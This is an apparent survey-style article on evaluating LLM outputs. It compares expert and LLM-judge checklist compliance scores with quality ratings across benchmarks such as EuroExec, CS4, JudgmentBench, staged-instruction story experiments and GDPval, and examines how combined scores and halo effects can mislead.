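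Under this rule, good writing can't make up for missing content. If the rubric scores were divided by 5 and averaged with the checklist scores, Fable 5 would get 0.68 and the experts 0.91. Their Solve Rates are 39.4% and 92.4%, so the combined score alone still shows that Fable 5 is far behind.

Solve Rate doesn't show which threshold an answer missed. The paper reproduces one model's answer to the grocery question with both sets of marks:

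| | Domain | Reasoning | Actionability | Communication | Localization | Mean | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 2 of 8 |
| The other grader | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 of 8 |

One grader thought this memo was well made but missing most of what it needed, much like the landlord's first letter, while the other thought it was simply a bad memo. Solve Rate records both judgments as the same failure.

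For strong models, whether an answer counts as solved probably depends mostly on the checklist. Fable 5's average rubric score over the full set is more than a point above the rubric threshold, while its average checklist score is only 1.9 percentage points above the checklist threshold. Its Solve Rate is therefore close to its pass rate on the checklist alone. Mistral Large averages 3.04 on the rubric and 37.8% on the checklist, so many of its answers may fail on the rubric too.

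Solve Rate also magnifies differences near the threshold. On the full set, Fable 5 beats Claude Opus 4.8 by 10.4 points on the checklist but by 22.8 points in Solve Rate (56.9% against 34.1%). Solve Rate can also reverse a ranking that the rubric and checklist agree on. On the 33 questions, Opus 4.8 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on both but behind it in Solve Rate. That reversal depends on two verdicts out of 66, so it may well be chance.

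Arnal and colleagues rightly call their thresholds generous. An answer to the grocery question needs only five of the eight items to count as solved, so it could in principle pass without making a clear recommendation, which is the first item on the list.

Still, EuroExec readers can look up the separate scores. *Xpertbench* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, has experts write yes/no checkpoints for each task, usually 15 to 40, and label each one with a dimension, such as constraint satisfaction, depth of analysis or linguistic quality. It combines the checkpoints into one weighted score and breaks the results down by profession rather than by dimension. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 66.2%, but the table doesn't show whether it lost the other third by breaking constraints or by writing badly.

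### One grader's two scores agree more than two graders do

In EuroExec, checklist and rubric scores correlate at 0.69 across individual gradings. This is about the same as the correlation between the Reasoning attribute and the other four attributes (0.68), and higher than the equivalent correlation for Communication (0.63).

Arnal and colleagues also compared how the instruments rank the answers to a question. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of answers ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A tau of 0.68 means about 84% of pairs are in the same order, ignoring ties.

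| Orders compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Same grader, preference and rubric | 0.77 |
| Same grader, checklist and rubric | 0.68 |
| Same grader, preference and checklist | 0.67 |
| Two graders, both by checklist | 0.43 |
| Two graders, both by rubric | 0.35 |
| Two graders, both by preference | 0.34 |

A grader's checklist ranking of the answers matches their own rubric ranking more closely than it matches another grader's checklist ranking. This suggests that much of the agreement between the checklist and the rubric comes from the same person using both.

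The correlations allow a rough test. Between two graders of the same answer, the correlation is 0.52 on the checklist and 0.29 on the rubric. Random errors in either score weaken the correlation between them. If a grader's errors on the checklist were unrelated to their errors on the rubric, then even if compliance and quality went together perfectly, the highest correlation anyone could expect would be

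> √(0.52 × 0.29) ≈ 0.39

The actual figure is 0.69, so graders who give an answer a higher checklist score than their colleague does must also tend to give it a higher rubric score. A halo effect would produce this, and so would differences in strictness, although most graders' average rubric scores fall between 3.5 and 4.0, which limits how much strictness can explain. Sound grading could also produce it, since an expert who spots an error that a colleague missed may be right to take off marks on both instruments.

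Whichever explanation is correct, 0.69 overstates how closely compliance and quality are related in the answers themselves. A better measure would be the correlation between one grader's checklist score and the other grader's rubric score, which the paper's tables don't include. For a new benchmark, the simplest precaution is to give the checklist to one expert and the rubric to another, for the same reason that an LLM judge should score compliance and quality in separate calls.

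Graders agreed more when using the checklist than the rubric, as one would expect of a list of specific requirements. When two graders marked the same item, the least common combination was one hit and one miss, so most disagreements involved a partial mark. But checklists aren't always more consistent. *Ready to run the wards?*, a study of final-year medical students' clinical skills, found that two raters' checklist scores for history taking correlated at 0.34 and their overall ratings at 0.45. For physical examinations, the correlation was higher for checklist scores (0.57) than for overall ratings (0.44).

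The relationship between checklist scores and overall ratings also varies in medical exams. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores correlated at only 0.19 with a rating of overall performance, while a nine-item competency scale correlated with that rating at 0.85. The checklist had poor reliability, so the 0.19 may reflect noise rather than a real difference between following the steps and performing well. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* found a mostly positive relationship in exams for medical students in Saudi Arabia, but its strength depended on the course and the task. EuroExec's 0.69 is therefore a poor guide to results on other benchmarks.

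### Why the models' checklist scores are so low

Some of the gap between Fable 5's two scores comes from how Arnal and colleagues chose the questions. Before accepting a question, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, answer it five times and a Gemini model mark the answers against the checklist. If the answers met more than 60% of the items on average, the author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Authors needed about 30 attempts on average.

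The finished benchmark therefore contains only questions on which a fairly capable model missed at least 40% of the checklist. Judging by the number of questions in each difficulty band, Haiku averaged between 31% and 49% on them. Fable 5 scored well above that, at 61.9%, but this doesn't show how many such requirements it would meet in ordinary executive work. No similar rule lowered the rubric scores. Authors made the checklist harder until a model failed it and left the rubric as it was, which would create a gap between the two scores even if models were equally good at both.

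This filter removed, for example, a question in which the head of an American software company has to pick one European country to enter, with a budget of €55 million and at most 140 new hires. The five checklist items included recommending exactly one country, fitting the budget and hiring limit, and staying consistent with the board's constraints. The test answers met 96% of the checklist, so the question was too easy. The items mostly restate the prompt, and models are good at meeting stated conditions.

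A separate check rejected any question that revealed its own checklist items, so the low checklist scores mainly reflect missed implicit constraints and don't show that models disobey instructions. Explicit constraints count towards the quality score, through the Reasoning attribute. For example, a memo that broke the grocery chain's debt limit could lose marks for quality without missing any checklist items.

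The two kinds of constraint can also conflict. The grocery question has a one-page limit, which isn't on the checklist. The checklist requires the main risks and a remedy for each, a breakdown of the investment, and comparisons of revenue, margin, labour costs and profit with a scenario in which the company stays out of Italy. The model's memo was about 500 words and left out most of this. A model that ignored the page limit would have had more room to meet the checklist. Across the benchmark, though, longer answers scored only slightly better on the checklist (a correlation of 0.11), so limited space can't explain much of the overall shortfall.

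*OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark in which models write computer games, makes some requirements public and keeps others hidden. Human testers found that the games met 85.4% of the public requirements and 60.0% of the hidden ones. This fits the idea that models do worse on requirements they haven't been told about, but the evidence is weak because only one person tested each game and an LLM judge passed about 47% of each kind.

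The experts whose answers scored 94.9% had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. Their score shows that a single answer can meet nearly all of a checklist and that other experts recognise when it does, but not how an equally experienced executive would do with only the question. That executive might well leave out the labour-cost comparison too, and if outsiders averaged 60%, Fable 5 would look about as good as a professional.

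Knowing the checklist helped the experts who wrote answers less on the rubric, because its attributes are general. The 0.29-point gap may therefore be the better estimate of their lead in overall quality. Graders ranked an expert's answer first in 74% of cases, so the lead seems real. But the graders had also marked the checklists, and they may have preferred an answer partly because it covered every item.

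EuroExec therefore gives good evidence that experts can rate an answer highly while finding that it omits much of what another expert required. It gives much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because its questions were selected to find such cases.

### Other studies with expert graders

Few studies have collected separate compliance and quality scores from experts. In *HelloBench* (2024), annotators marked a checklist and then gave an overall score based on it, so the two scores were unlikely to differ much. The paper used these scores to work out how much each checklist item should count. *ResearchQA* (2025) asked experts how fully answers to research questions covered each item on a list, and which of two answers was better. The experts rated only 12.3% of the items as completely covered. The paper used both kinds of judgment to test LLM judges, not to check whether the better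 answers were also more complete.

In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers wrote checklists for the work of junior colleagues, such as financial models, slides and memos, often with more than 100 pass-or-fail items per task. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client. Work can therefore score over 50% on a checklist and still not be ready to send to a client, so EuroExec's threshold of 60% looks low for work sent out unedited.

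Checklists can also miss differences in quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", which were supposed to differ in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. On some tasks, a lawyer scored one answer from each level with an expert-written checklist, and on others, the lawyer compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one in each pair.

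The answer from the higher level got the higher checklist score in 54.2% of pairs (counting ties as half), close to the 50% expected by chance. In direct comparisons, lawyers picked that answer 66.9% of the time. The difference became much larger when Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments for each task, with an average correlation with the intended order of 0.150 for checklists and 0.908 for comparisons. This is because pooling cancels out individual lawyers' errors but can't add anything that the checklist doesn't cover. Answers from different levels received the same marks on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

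The better answers were also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that a high compliance score can hide mediocre work. In a follow-up, the researchers had the model rewrite weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and lawyers who had judged the original pairs judged the new ones. The share preferring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer about 57% of the time at equal length, which is close to the checklists' 54.2%. Much of what the checklists missed may therefore have been length, unless the longer answers were better because they covered more. The lawyers had no general quality rubric, so the study can't show whether one would have caught the differences that the checklists missed.

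## Experiments that vary the instructions and measure both scores

In the studies with experts, the prompts stayed the same and the answers varied. An experimenter can instead change the instructions, keep the models the same and check whether compliance and quality change together. If both scores always fell by the same amount, one could replace the other.

### More constraints, or harder ones

In an early experiment of this kind, Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (*CS4*, 2024) attached 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints to each of 100 story ideas. GPT-4 wrote a story from the idea alone, and six small models then had to revise it to fit the constraints in about 500 words. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each constraint was met, counting partly met constraints as unmet, and rated coherence out of 5.

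Compliance and coherence fell at different rates. When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 23, Llama 2's stories stayed about equally coherent, but the share of constraints they met fell by 25%, so a quality score alone would not have shown the decline. From 7 to 39 constraints, the share met fell by about 35% for Llama 2 and 20% for Gemma.

CS4 also has a combined score, the share of constraints met multiplied by coherence on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper gives this score at 39 constraints and the drop from 7, so the starting score is the sum of the two. These are the results for constraints that GPT-4 extracted from human-written stories:

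| Model | Combined score, 7 constraints | Combined score, 39 constraints | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo Instruct | 0.71 | 0.37 | 843 |
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.47 | 657 |
| Llama 2 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 513 |
| Gemma | 0.63 | 0.48 | 488 |
| OLMo SFT | 0.55 | 0.33 | 572 |
| OLMo Base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 531 |

Gemma rises from fourth place to first, so a benchmark with seven constraints per prompt would have ranked a different model first. The combined score may also reward breaking instructions. OLMo Instruct's stories ran far over the 500-word limit, and Atmakuru and colleagues suspect that the extra length helped it beat OLMo SFT.

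These models are old, and the best current ones do much better. On LIFT-Bench, Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 still scored above 0.7 with the most constraints, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano fell from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.5. But LIFT-Bench doesn't score writing quality separately, so it can't show whether the writing also got worse.

In *UNSPECIFIC*, a follow-up to CS4, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) kept the number of constraints at 39 but changed the kind of constraint. They noticed that constraints extracted from a single article are often so specific that a model can just paste them into its answer. They had a model write constraints that two similar articles both satisfied, then make the easiest ones harder. On news articles, the share of constraints GPT-5 Mini met fell from 89.7% to 78.2%, while its coherence hardly changed (3.36 against 3.28 out of 5).

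Models with similar compliance could also differ widely in coherence. Given the more general constraints, LFM2 24B met 79.0% of them and Gemma 3n E4B met 77.8%, but LFM2's stories scored 1.90 for coherence and Gemma's scored 3.12.

### The same instructions, all at once or in stages

Adding constraints makes the task itself harder. Singh and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only when the model learned of each constraint. They wrote 160 story tasks in six genres and gave each to six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received the full instructions in one message and, in a separate conversation, the same instructions spread over 5 to 9 messages. This produced 960 matched pairs of stories.

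One task asks for a short story about a maintenance worker on a generation ship (a spacecraft whose voyage lasts several lifetimes) who believes she is the last human alive. The story must be in the second person, contain the phrase "cold silicon dawn", and show that she is really an android with a broken memory chip. It must end with her opening a hidden room full of children asleep in ice-cold pods.

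In the staged version, these instructions arrive in six messages. The model responds to each message before seeing the next, and its earlier responses stay in the conversation, but only its last response is scored.

The first message specifies that the worker is an android, so the model may well reveal this in its opening line. The instruction to make it a revelation comes four messages later. The model could then satisfy the constraint by adding a sentence about the memory chip, but readers would already know. If the model had received all the instructions at once, it could have hidden the fact from the start. Singh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, that models patch in late instructions instead of replanning the story, but they didn't test it.

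An LLM judge scored each final story against a checklist of its explicit constraints, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 per item. The compliance score, which Singh's team call adherence, is the mean of these item scores. The judge also rated five dimensions of quality, each from 1 to 5.

| Measure | All at once | In stages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (0–1) | 0.852 | 0.742 | −0.111 |
| Structure and coherence | 3.231 | 2.755 | −0.476 |
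| Craft | 3.044 | 2.796 | −0.248 |
| Genre effectiveness | 3.125 | 2.900 | −0.225 |
| Characterisation | 2.634 | 2.580 | −0.054 |
| Originality | 2.447 | 2.525 | +0.078 |

The fall in compliance equals two-thirds of an item on a six-item checklist, or 11% of the score's range. Structure fell by a similar share of its range, 12%. Both scores fell for all six models. Comedy accounted for 60 of the 160 tasks, but both declines were slightly larger when every genre had equal weight.

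The quality dimensions differed more from one another than structure did from compliance. The average of all five would fall by about 0.19, less than half as much as structure fell. A single quality score can therefore hide a weakness in one dimension, even when it is reported separately from compliance.

### What the staged condition changes besides timing

Singh's team adapted their design from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in stages.

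Splitting up instructions also changes their wording and order. In one of Singh's comedy tasks, the full version asks for a story "six sentences long", while the staged version asks for one "exactly six sentences long". Laban and Hayashi tested the effect of these changes by listing the reworded pieces in a single message. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so rewording explained little of the loss. It mattered more for small models. Llama 3.1 8B, which is also in Singh's experiment, kept 91.6%. Singh and colleagues did not run this check, so rewording may account for a small part of their results.

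Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating all the instructions in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when it got all the instructions at once, 59.1 when it got them in stages, and 76.6 when it got them in stages with the final reminder. The reminder recovered only about half the loss, which suggests that the earlier conversation lowers scores even when all the instructions are repeated. Running the same test on stories would help show whether models miss constraints because the instructions came much earlier or because they keep building on their first plot.

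### Pairs with equal compliance

In 180 of the 960 pairs, both stories had the same compliance score, but the two methods still differed in quality. The stories written all at once led on structure by 0.239 points (95% confidence interval 0.135 to 0.343), about half the gap across all pairs. The difference in craft disappeared. The staged stories led on originality by 0.361, characterisation by 0.233 and genre effectiveness by 0.133.

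The full set of pairs makes a fair comparison because every model wrote every story both ways. Picking out pairs by their compliance scores makes the comparison less fair, because the delivery itself affects compliance. Staged delivery usually lowers compliance, so a tie in compliance often means that the staged story went unusually well or the other one unusually badly. The 0.239 therefore doesn't reliably isolate the damage that staged delivery does to structure from the effect of forgotten constraints.

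If a model's first draft of the android story happens to suit all the later instructions, the final story will probably meet more constraints and hold together better. Ties would then include a disproportionate number of these staged stories, and 0.239 would understate the damage to structure. This could also explain why staged stories did better on originality and characterisation. But some staged stories may have tied only because the model added every constraint at the expense of the plot, in which case 0.239 would overstate the damage. The scores don't show which effect is larger. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is "conditional rather than experimental".

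Equal compliance scores can also come from different failures. One android story might leave out the phrase "cold silicon dawn", while another might leave out the ending with the room full of children. Both would meet five of six items, but the missing ending would probably hurt the structure more. Comparing only pairs that failed the same items would solve this problem, but not the problem of selection.

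### The judge and the human readers

The judge marked compliance and rated quality in the same call, so a halo effect could explain some of the overall gap in structure, even though the judge was instructed to rate quality independently of the checklist. A halo effect is less likely to explain the gap in the tied pairs, where the judge gave both stories the same compliance total.

To check the judge's ratings, three people read 50 of the pairs without knowing how each story was written. They rated structure at 3.513 for the stories written all at once and 2.987 for the staged ones. That gap of 0.527 is slightly larger than the judge's. The story written all at once scored higher in 35 pairs and lower in 10.

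The human raters often disagreed about individual stories (alpha was 0.201 for structure). One rater's mark for a single story therefore means little, but averaging over three raters and 50 pairs cancels out much of the disagreement. Agreement on originality was even lower, at 0.036. The human raters found the staged stories slightly less original, though that result could be chance, whereas the judge found them slightly more original. The small rise in the judge's originality scores is therefore weak evidence that staged delivery helps with anything.

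The three readers saw the checklist but didn't score it. Their ratings support the finding that structure scores fell, but they don't confirm that compliance fell or test whether structure still differs when compliance is equal. If ties were as common among their pairs as in the full set, they would have seen only about nine tied pairs. Seeing the checklist could also have made them rate structure more harshly in stories that missed an item.

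In a separate test on 30 other pairs, one reader per pair said which story followed the constraints better and which was better written. An LLM judge agreed with the reader on 63.3% of pairs for constraints but only 40.0% for writing. The judge's preference on writing stayed the same in 83.3% of pairs when the order of the stories was swapped, so it wasn't simply erratic. With only one reader per pair, we can't tell whether the judge or the reader had the more unusual taste.

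### Creative Integrity and the size of the decline

Singh and colleagues combine compliance, *A*, with the structure rating, *S*, into a score they call Creative Integrity:

> Creative Integrity = A × (S − 1) / 4

Subtracting 1 from the structure score and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A story that meets five of its six constraints and gets a 3 for structure scores 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.42. The mean over all stories fell from 0.488 to 0.347 when the instructions came in stages, so the models kept 71.2% of their Creative Integrity.

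Other summaries of the same stories make the decline look smaller:

| Summary | All at once | In stages | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance alone | 0.852 | 0.742 | 87% |
| Simple average of compliance and rescaled structure | 0.705 | 0.590 | 84% |
| Rescaled structure alone | 0.558 | 0.439 | 79% |
| Creative Integrity | 0.488 | 0.347 | 71% |

Multiplying the two scores compounds their losses, so Creative Integrity falls by a larger share than either score. The simple average falls by a share between the two, only slightly more than compliance alone. The loss could therefore be accurately reported as 13%, 16% or 29%, depending on the measure. The percentages also depend on the scale. Without the subtraction, structure falls from 3.231 to 2.755 and keeps 85% of its value.

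In this case the combined score shows the decline, but not how much of it comes from compliance and how much from structure. It also excludes the other four dimensions of quality, so changes in originality can't affect it.

The results for each model have the same limitation:

| Model | All at once | In stages | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.647 | 0.568 | 87.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.512 | 0.384 | 75.0% |
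| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.488 | 0.366 | 74.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.546 | 0.392 | 71.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.408 | 0.227 | 55.7% |
| Granite 4 H Tiny | 0.325 | 0.148 | 45.4% |

Mistral lost slightly more than Granite in absolute terms (0.181 against 0.177), but Granite kept a smaller share of its score because it started lower. Gemma did better with the instructions given in stages than any other model did with all of them at once, so for someone choosing among these six, the model matters more than how they deliver the instructions.

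All six are small models that Singh's team ran in compressed form, and the results may not carry over to the strongest ones. The loss can also be largely avoided on some tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports training that closed 75–100% of the gap on mathematics problems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents to answer questions, and at least one performed nearly as well when the question came in pieces. Neither experiment involved stories, so it remains unclear whether such models would also keep a plot coherent.

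### A fixed word limit and a shrinking prompt

In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi (2025) kept one constraint fixed and varied the length of the prompt around it. Nine models had to explain each of eight concepts, such as recursion and impressionism, in exactly 35 words. The full prompts had about 135 words, and GPT-5.1 shortened them to versions of about 69, 27, 13 and 2 words. Three LLM judges scored every answer from 0 to 10 for compliance with the word limit and, separately, for accuracy.

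Average compliance was 8.03 with the full prompt, 6.54 with the 27-word prompt and 8.12 with the two-word prompt. Accuracy rose slowly but steadily as the prompts got longer. The correlation between the two scores was 0.193, and Baxi concludes from this that they measure independent abilities. The judges agreed far more on compliance (a kappa of 0.90) than on accuracy (0.25).

Baxi attributes the dip to medium-length prompts having enough material to invite a full explanation but not stressing the limit. In a follow-up with the 27-word prompts, he removed phrases from the models' standing instructions that encouraged helpful, comprehensive answers. The models then complied perfectly in 57 of 72 cases. GPT-5's explanation of impressionism, for example, shrank from 149 words to 24.

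The high compliance with two-word prompts is misleading because those prompts are too short to state the length limit of about 35 words. A model that sees only the name of a concept isn't following an instruction if its answer happens to be that long. Only the longer prompts test compliance, since the judges applied the limit even when the model hadn't been told about it.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Nine models and eight concepts make 72 combinations, but parts of the analysis refer to 81. Only three of the nine models in the main results table appear in the follow-up's table. Compliance with the 27-word prompts averages 6.54 out of 10 in the main results, but in the follow-up it starts between 0.08 and 0.29 out of 1. The reported average improvement of 598% depends on that low starting point. Starting from the main results' average, which is 0.654 on the follow-up's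 scale, perfect compliance would be an improvement of only 53%.

The scoring of the length limit is also unclear. Under the published rubric, a 24-word answer is 11 words off target and should get 4 or 5 out of 10, but GPT-5's average in the follow-up, which includes that answer, is listed as perfect. Counting the words with a program would have avoided this problem. The finding that models obey a length limit better when they aren't encouraged to be comprehensive is plausible, but these figures can't show how much better.

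The low correlation is also only weak evidence that compliance and accuracy are independent, because the judges' disagreement about accuracy would push any correlation towards zero. In the main results table, the nine models' average compliance and accuracy scores correlate at about 0.94, with o3 first and Gemini 2.5 Flash last on both. Ranking the models by either score would give nearly the same order, even if compliance is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one answer.

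## Released models' results broken down by requirement

Few benchmarks that rank released models are designed to separate compliance from quality. But when a paper publishes a result for each requirement as well as the average, readers can see how the results differ between requirements.

### One failure among six formatting rules

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write short business texts, such as a marketing email for a credit card or a memo announcing a smartphone. Each of the 4,000 prompts includes 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21, so each constraint appears in about 2,000 prompts. Six of the 21 constraints concern formatting. One tells the model to organise the body into lists "using only dashes". The other five cover the number of paragraphs, their length, a marker at the start, another at the end, and the use of JSON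 (a format that programs can read).

| Model | Dashed lists | Mean of the other five | Formatting overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

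The formatting score is the unweighted mean of the six rates, so a model that fails one constraint every time loses at most 1/6 (about 0.17). DeepSeek-R1 failed the list constraint 93% of the time and still scored 0.77. On the other five constraints, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini and Mixtral both scored 0.84 overall, but Gemini failed the list constraint most of the time and wrote the right number of paragraphs 99% of the time. Mixtral met the list constraint more than half the time but wrote the right number of paragraphs only 57% of the time.

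Averaging all 21 constraints hides even more. Qwen3's mean is 0.91 and Llama 3.1 8B's is 0.92, although Qwen3 scores 63 points lower on lists. That gap alone would put Qwen3's mean three points behind, but Qwen3 makes up more than half of the deficit on other constraints. The gap on lists would matter to a company whose software can only read dashed lists.

Each rate is based on about 2,000 answers, so the margin of error is at most about 2 points and chance can't explain the gap. The checking method might explain some of it. A program passes an answer if at least half of its lines start with a dash. Short lists separated by headings and introductory sentences can therefore fail. Lists with asterisks for bullets can fail too, which is correct because dashes were required. It's unclear from the 7% whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote no lists or wrote them in another style.

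The constraints can also conflict. The paragraph counter splits the text at every line break, so it counts a list of eight items as eight paragraphs, which is over the limit of three. The three models that comply least often with the list constraint comply most often with the paragraph limit, which suggests a trade-off. But a trade-off can't be the whole explanation, because Purpura's team found that compliance with the two constraints was positively correlated within Qwen3's answers (0.585) and within Gemini's (0.796).

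GPT-4o-mini scored texts from 0 to 10 on semantic constraints, such as having a clear purpose. A 5, which the instructions define as neutral, counts as a pass. This may be one reason all seven models averaged over 95% on these constraints.

The models tested here are not the best current ones. Purpura and colleagues ran small versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 in compressed form. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, four frontier configurations broke the required format in 1 of 308 runs, while six low-cost ones did so in 33 of 462.

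### Constraints spread over a conversation

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on harder constraints and reported two scores. In most tasks, the user states constraints at different points in a conversation, and the model must meet all of them in its final reply. The earlier replies are fixed, so every model continues the same conversation.

In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must become the first word of the next. In the final message, the user asks for a more elegant version without repeating either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

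That task belongs to a set of 1,245, each with one to three constraints on form that programs check. A second set of 1,471 tasks has a median of six items each, about things such as tone, audience or persona. Programs check about a fifth of these items, and three LLM judges mark the rest. In one of these tasks, the model plays a social media strategist whose knowledge ends in early 2023, and the user asks for the best hashtags in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as current and failed the item that required it to admit the limits of its knowledge. Xu's team call the second set the "rubric split", but it measures compliance, as the first set does, because each task has its own checklist.

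Both scores are all-or-nothing. The last column below adds a plain mean of the two, which the paper doesn't report.

| Model | Checked by programs (%) | Rubric split (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 72.9 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 76.5 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 70.9 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 71.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 | 46.4 |
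| Qwen3 32B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 33.7 |

No model led on both form and the rubric split. Gemini 3.5 Flash is 4.7 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on form and 5.6 behind on the rubric split, so averaging the two scores would put the models within half a point of each other. Across all 14 models, however, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.92. The second score mainly helps readers who are choosing among the strongest models.

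Gemini 3.1 Pro's 16.9-point lead over Opus 4.6 on form is more secure than Opus's 3.6-point lead on the rubric split. The published counts imply that about 6% of Opus's answers on form were empty, probably because a provider's filter blocked the prompts, but Gemini would still lead if Opus had passed all of those tasks. On the rubric split, Opus had several advantages. It wrote the tasks, the benchmark kept only tasks that Opus had solved at least once in up to eight attempts, and Opus was one of the three judges. Its lead is 6.0 points when it judges, 3.2 when GPT-OSS 120B does and 1.6 when GPT-5.5 does. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the smallest of these leads could easily be chance.

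The scores also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. Xu and colleagues let the proprietary models reason but turned reasoning off for most of the others. In a separate test, turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B's form score from 22.3% to 37.6%, higher than Opus 4.6's.

On average, models met 90.6% of the individual items in the rubric split but only 37.5% of the constraints on form. The 53-point gap between the two columns reflects differences in difficulty and grading strictness as well as the kind of constraint, so it can't by itself show that models handle tone and audience better than format. The constraints on form come from the benchmark that Pyatkin and colleagues built, and some are extremely hard. One asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models failed it in all 369 attempts. The graders also differ. A program will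 fail a poem over "Sea-light", while Wen and colleagues found that LLM judges miss many violations.

Finer breakdowns are also noisy, because each model has at most about 50 observations for each of the 54 types of constraint on form. If a model's true pass rate on one type is 40%, the standard error is about 7 points, so the measured rates of two equally good models could easily differ by 10 points. Testing all 54 types at the usual 5% level would produce two or three "significant" differences between them by chance. Xu's team sensibly report results for seven broad families of constraints instead.

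Purpura's team are less cautious in interpreting results by a constraint's position in the prompt. They report that Claude's and Gemini's compliance jumped for the nineteenth constraint and dropped abruptly for the twentieth, and suggest that differences in architecture may explain such patterns. Only about 200 of their prompts have a twentieth constraint, so at least part of this could be noise.

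Both of ComplexIF's scores measure compliance, so they can't identify work that is good but fails its purpose. Kimi K2 Instruct produced such work on *APEX-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, where it scored 75.0% for code quality on one set of tasks but solved only 18.3% of them. In banking, Lau and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was best overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 led on client readiness (63%) and on risk and compliance (46%).

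### Why experts rejected the models' work

A human preference can hide as much detail as an average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tested models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compared each model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and explained their choice. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6% and GPT-5 second with 38.8%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*.

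In a revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues used a language model to sort the experts' explanations by type of failure. The figures are percentages of all 1,980 comparisons for each model.

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested file or other deliverable missing | 1.8 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Required content missing | 3.8 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
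| Required visuals missing | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Wrong format | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Broken formatting | 2.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Unusable files | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Factual errors | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The first four rows are failures to follow instructions, and they account for more than half of the listed reasons for every model. Gemini and Grok have similar totals (33% and 35%), but experts complained about broken formatting almost twice as often with Grok as with Gemini, and twice as often with GPT-5 as with Claude. Formatting affects the main score because most tasks call for formatted files. PDFs, Excel files and "other" formats make up over 80% of the deliverables, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude had the highest win rate on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led.

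The first version of the paper said that Claude lost mostly because it failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors and had the fewest problems with instructions. In the later table, however, GPT-5 has slightly more instruction failures than Claude (10.0% against 8.5%), and more instruction failures than formatting failures (5.9%).

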